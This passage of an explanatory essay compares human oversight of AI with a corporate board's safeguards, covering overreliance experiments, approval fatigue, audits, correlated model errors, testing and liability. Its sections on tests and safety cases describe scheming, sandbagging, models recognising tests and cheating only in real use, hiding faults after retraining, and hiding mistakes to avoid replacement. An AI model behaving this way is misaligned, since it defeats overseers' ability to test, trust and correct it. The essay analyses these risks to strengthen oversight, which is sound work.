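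In small and medium mazes, drawing the AI's suggested path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, 50 squares on each side, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the path, because following a line takes much less work than solving the maze. Writing the same path out as "left, left, up, right" was no better than giving no explanation. When the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, the 15 people who saw it never accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

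Overreliance is therefore partly a choice that depends on effort and reward. But Vasconcelos and colleagues designed their explanations so that every mistake appeared as a line through a wall, and a real AI's mistakes often have no such visible sign.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. They checked whether the explanation in each of 29 experiments let people verify the answer. In the five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 had such a result, and in those, people did just as well without the explanation. Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known, so hindsight may have influenced their sorting.

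Explanations that look alike can differ in how easy they are to check. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the reader can check the answer at a glance. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the cheerful phrases, the reader still has to read the rest of the review. An explanation may also let the reader reject an answer without showing what the right answer is. For example, if an AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the reader knows the route is wrong, but not that the maze has no way out.

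On this account, an AI can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose it is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let people tell when it is right. Someone who is right half the time alone would use the AI's correct answers and solve the remaining problems themselves. They would be right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of the time.

Fok and Weld also argue that for a single decision, it matters more whether people can verify an explanation than whether it is faithful. The tax agent could give the reviewer a table of sample orders with the tax that the old and new code charge on each. She could work out the tax on a few of them by hand. If she also picked some orders herself, the agent's samples would be equally useful whatever its reasons for choosing them. She would still want to know the agent's real reasons when deciding how much to trust it next time.

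Language models can now write helpful explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 72.5% of LSAT questions correctly with a model's explanations and 48.5% with only the AI's answers. They recovered from wrong answers 27.5% of the time without explanations and more often with them, though still less than half the time. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check an explanation against the text. Other tasks may require evidence from elsewhere. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures how well explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and finds that improving this requires outside information suited to the subject.

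### Reviewing an agent's work

An agent's work is harder to check than a single answer because a mistake can occur at any step. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Participants working with the agent got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

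The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one using the old display. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. These samples are tiny, but the pattern resembles what happened with arguments for a single answer.

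Professionals take shortcuts too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. Few watched their agents at work. When they reviewed the results, they often relied on four assumptions:

- The agent did what its plan described.
- Code that passes its tests is correct.
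- A quick look is enough to notice problems.
- It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar material.

The last is the most worrying, because it leads people to check least when the subject is unfamiliar. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". Others were stricter, and one read and approved every line of any serious project. Relying on tests is sensible when the tests are good. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more material than people can review, but they didn't measure how many errors got through.

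Thorough checking has its own problems. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. A tired or bored overseer may lack self-control and motivation. The paper cites a theory that an effective overseer needs both, along with knowledge and the power to intervene.

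### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask permission before they act. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn of approval fatigue, where people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. Their approval is still recorded even when they have paid no attention to the request.

More reliable agents can make this worse. Suppose it takes two minutes to check a request properly, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. An overseer who checks every request will find a harmful one about every 33 hours. If the agent improves until only one request in 10,000 is harmful, she will find one about every eight weeks of full-time checking. Approving without looking will seem fine nearly every time, much as it did to the people in the maze experiments who had little to gain from checking.

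Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, grouping related actions into one review, and having overseers write down their own view before seeing the agent's. They also recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks, and planting known mistakes in the agent's work. If one request in 50 contained a planted mistake, the overseer would have something to find every 100 minutes, and her employer would learn how many she misses. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse.

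Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on other people's research, and they consider several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions while a plan is already under way. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that better explanations are part of the solution, but say these can't stop people getting tired during a long session. They also worry that developers will treat careless approvals as a sign of success and train agents to get more of them.

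### Does relying on AI erode the skill to check it?

Mitchell and colleagues also claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper about the irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice, and they are least prepared when it fails and they have to step in.

The best-known evidence that people lose skill when they rely on AI comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a study at several hospitals compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the doctors started using it routinely. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the study was observational and covered only 19 doctors, and the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. If the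 doctors had lost skill, one would also expect them to find fewer adenomas per examination and fewer advanced growths, but neither measure fell significantly.

There is better evidence that doing well with AI doesn't mean doing well without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask an AI for help only in the second. Judging those who used it by their second-phase results would overestimate how well they did in the third. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review in which several studies found a similar pattern. People did better while they had generative AI, but once they lost it, they did no better than others, and sometimes worse. These results show that help from AI can hide a lack of skill, which is different from destroying a skill people already had.

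Hardly any of this research measures people's ability to check an AI's work. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people over three rounds of surveys and inferred from their falling confidence that this ability had declined. Their confidence could also have fallen because they had learned how difficult checking is.

Beginners may be at greater risk than experts because they might never acquire the skill. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study in which people with access to generative AI were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used it passively, and didn't work significantly faster. The tax reviewer's successor will need both skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. If the shop had its reviewers write some of the tax code themselves each month, and also planted errors for them to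 find, it could see whether they were getting worse from year to year.

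## Which of a board's safeguards can be applied to AI?

Company directors have safeguards beyond their own reading of management's reports. They can hire an auditor, get a second opinion, look at the company's results, sue a manager who breaks the law, or dismiss one who does badly. Overseers of AI can do something similar in each case, though it often protects them less. They can also do a few things to an AI system that no board could do to a manager.

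### Independent audit

Google DeepMind used a comparison with human staff in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, as used inside the company, couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals. Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, DeepMind reasoned, so a model under the same oversight would need the stealth of a highly skilled person. According to DeepMind, it would also need a basic awareness of its situation. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of these requirements.

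Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months. They found that DeepMind had asserted, but not demonstrated, that human oversight works. The safety case didn't specify who would review the model's work, who could approve its actions, how quickly anyone could intervene or how the model would be shut down.

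The reviewers also gave examples of organisations where ordinary oversight had failed. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. But they show that a single change can do enormous damage without stealth once somebody has approved it.

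The review doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and DeepMind had listed several of the weaknesses itself. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case in its deployment decision. Still, they found a serious gap in about four person-months, working mainly from published documents. They could check only the argument, whereas a financial auditor can also check a company's account balance with its bank.

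Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review its compliance by January 31, 2027, which would make actual directors part of the oversight. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

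Illinois has made audits compulsory for large AI developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, applies to every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, those with annual revenue above $500 million must also hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

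However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. In the corporate fraud cases that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied, auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client half the time. The Illinois audit also checks compliance with the law's requirements for a safety framework, a document in which the developer sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. The law lists the topics, but the developer decides much of the content. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a developer fully follows a weak framework. A company has less freedom with its accounts, because accounting standards determine what it may count as profit.

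### A second opinion

A board that doubts a plan can pay another firm to assess it. An overseer of AI can do the same for a few cents by asking a second model, but the second assessment helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

Agreement alone doesn't show how similar two models are. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. A common measure of similarity therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

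$$k = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, *k* would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for whether models give the same wrong answer and how much probability they assign to each option. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar ability from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

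The researchers also had nine models judge free-form answers from 39 others. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model as right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. More accurate models naturally resemble good judges, but the preference remained after they accounted for accuracy.

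Later measurements also found different models making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the two have no publicly known connection. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a person who didn't know the law couldn't have told which answer was right.

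A model's confidence may not help identify wrong answers either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT and Claude models were confident when they gave the same wrong answers, though the sample was very small.

An obvious remedy is to choose a reviewer from a different developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may help less than expected. Suppose two models each accept a share *p* of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

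$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

| False claims each model accepts | Correlation between errors | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 (identical mistakes) | 20.0% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0 (unrelated mistakes) | 4.0% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read models' verdicts from their internal activity, and found the drop from 0.36 to 0.26 when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. In the table, that drop removes less than two percentage points of shared errors, while halving each model's error rate removes more than five. In their experiments, pairing models from different families made almost no difference to shared errors, which fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

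Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, then by a standard formula *n* judges are worth *n*/(1 + (*n*−1)ρ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.44, nine judges would be worth about two votes, and a thousand would be worth fewer than 2.3.

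Overseers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and, when asked separately, that 61 is larger than 72, they must have made the same mistake. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions like this revealed at least 11% without an answer key. But the method misses the error when a model confidently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because the model doesn't contradict itself. Better models contradict themselves less often, so the method finds fewer of their mistakes.

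Human experts share errors too, because they have read many of the same textbooks. The safest second opinion comes from a different method. For the online shop's tax code, the reviewer would probably learn more by having an accountant work through ten difficult orders than by asking five more models to read the code.

### Good results in tests

Directors can judge a chief executive partly by the company's profits, even if they don't know how she earned them. A new AI system has little history, so its overseers have to rely mostly on tests.

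*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to have Claude run a small vending machine in its office. The first attempt lost money, partly because Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost. The second, with improved models and another AI agent acting as "CEO", did much better. But when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Its results in Anthropic's office were a poor guide to how it would handle customers at the newspaper.

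A large number of tests can also check very few things. DeepMind's safety case used eleven tests of situational awareness, but Barrett and colleagues found that nine of them were essentially the same test of whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. Most tests ran in a single session, so they would have missed any awareness that builds up when a system keeps notes from one session to the next.

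Confirming that failures are very rare takes an impractical number of tests. To be 95% confident that a system's probability of failure per use is no higher than *p*, overseers need about 3/*p* tests without a failure. Barrett and colleagues note that safety engineers typically demand failure probabilities of around one in a billion when a system could cause severe harm. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion tests without a failure, in conditions that match real use.

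Models may also recognise that they are in a test, because a made-up task can look too tidy or offer too convenient an opportunity to cheat. A model that notices might behave well because it is hiding something, or because training rewarded good behaviour in similar situations. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests of situational awareness are especially vulnerable to this, because a more aware model is better able to tell when it has a reason to fail.

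Suppose a model cheats on 1% of the tasks it takes to be real but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. Developers who run 1,000 tests have about a 61% chance of seeing no cheating. If the model couldn't tell tests from real work, the chance would be less than 1 in 20,000.

Developers can make tests more realistic and check the model's internal activity for signs of suspicion that it is being tested. But a model can also treat real use as a test. In the malicious software incident that Anthropic investigated, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet. A model trained on many artificial tasks might take risks in real use because it treats the situation as a simulation with nothing at stake.

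Results from real use don't have this weakness, and overseers should use them wherever mistakes show up quickly and are easy to fix. Customers who paid too much tax will soon tell the shop, but those who paid too little are much less likely to.

### Who pays when something goes wrong?

A chief executive who falsifies the accounts can lose her savings, career and freedom. An AI system has none of these, so the law has to act on the people who build and use it. This can still work, because a developer who expects to pay for a model's mistakes has a reason to train and test it carefully.

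The new American laws create only a modest threat. In Illinois, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold for the audit rules. If that developer had a one-in-five chance of paying the $1 million, and cared only about the fine, it would save money by skipping any safety measure that cost more than $200,000. Bad publicity and lost customers may well deter developers more than the fines do.

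People who suffer harm can't sue under the Illinois law or New York's RAISE Act, because both expressly rule out private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California also leaves civil penalties to its attorney general, but lets covered employees sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger. These limits on lawsuits under the new laws don't by themselves prevent someone from suing for ordinary negligence.

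It may be unclear whom to sue. If the tax agent undercharges thousands of customers, the fault could lie with the company that trained the model, the one that built it into a coding agent, or the shop that merged the change. The tax authority will probably go to the shop first, because the shop owes the tax. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents increase the information gaps between such companies. The shop may then have to pay for a mistake that only the developer knew enough to prevent.

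### Dismissal

In some ways, an AI system is easier to dismiss than a manager. It has no contract to pay out and no allies on the board, and a shop that rents a model can often switch to another in an afternoon. But the replacement may share many of the old model's mistakes. And if nobody at the shop has worked on the tax code for two years, the shop can't easily stop using AI for that work.

Dismissal also works partly as a threat. Managers try harder and take fewer liberties because they want to keep their jobs. An AI system may not care whether it is replaced. If it does care, the threat gives it a reason to hide its mistakes, just as a chief executive may tell a strict board less.

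European law requires something close to a power of dismissal. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, which applies to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets into a university. The company that supplies such a system must make it possible for the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
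- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice, known as automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last detail matters because stopping halfway can do harm. If the shop stopped its agent in the middle of an update, half its orders might use the new tax rules and half the old ones. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions, including for some police work.

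The rule was supposed to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed it. According to a statement from its Council, *Artificial Intelligence*, the requirements will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027 and to high-risk systems built into products from August 2, 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force.

Article 14 describes what an overseer needs, including several things that experiments have found people lack. But it requires companies to enable overseers to do the job, which is easier than ensuring they do it well. People who know about automation bias may still give in to it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also find that the law unevenly divides responsibility for countering this bias between the companies that supply AI systems and those that use them.

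Many AI agents will fall outside the rule because, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, most count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The shop's tax agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly, because agents are meant to work largely without people.

A stop button also has to be quick to use. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so the firm would have lost about $100 million while a committee took ten minutes to agree on what was happening.

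### What a board can't do with a manager

A director can't rerun a manager's decision with a smaller bonus to see whether he would choose differently, but this kind of test is routine with an AI system. The tax reviewer could give the agent the same refund problem 300 times and mention a tight deadline in half of the runs, to see whether it cuts more corners. Reruns are better at revealing what influences a system than whether it is right, because a mistake that the agent makes every time looks like a settled view.

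Overseers can also keep far better records than the meeting minutes directors get. A company can store every instruction an agent received, every file it opened and every change it made. If the shop discovers that the agent mishandled gift cards, it can search two years of records for every affected order. Finding a problem that nobody has noticed is harder, because no person can read all the records. If another AI reads them, the overseer is relying on a second opinion again.

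Retraining is the biggest advantage of supervising an AI rather than a manager. A developer can change how every copy of a model behaves at once, which is more than a company can achieve by sending a manager on a course. A shop that rents the model can't retrain it, so it can only report a fault and wait for the developer. Retraining can also teach a model to hide a fault instead of removing it, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning showed. Unlike a chief executive with ten good years behind her, a retrained model is partly new, so its old record is weaker evidence of what it will do next.

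Barrett and colleagues list differences that make AI systems harder to oversee than staff. AI systems work faster than staff and produce more than people can realistically review. Companies have a financial incentive to check them less, and people tend to become less vigilant as their trust grows. AI systems may also help write the software used to monitor AI systems. Overseers would then depend on tools built partly by the systems they are supposed to check.

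Many copies of a system can also share one flaw. Suppose 1,000 shops each employ a bookkeeper, and each bookkeeper independently has a 1% chance of misreading a new rule on refunds. About ten shops will get it wrong. If all 1,000 shops instead use copies of one agent with the same 1% chance of misreading the rule, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no shop gets it wrong and a 1% chance that every shop does. An insurer would much rather cover the bookkeepers. On the other hand, the first shop to notice the agent's mistake would expose it in all of them, and a single correction could fix it everywhere.

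Reruns and retraining help overseers most before a system has spread, which is a good reason to release it gradually. If only ten shops used the agent for the first three months, a mistake that customers noticed in that time would affect 1% as many customers as if all 1,000 shops had used it. But a mistake found only in a tax audit three years later would already have reached all 1,000 shops.
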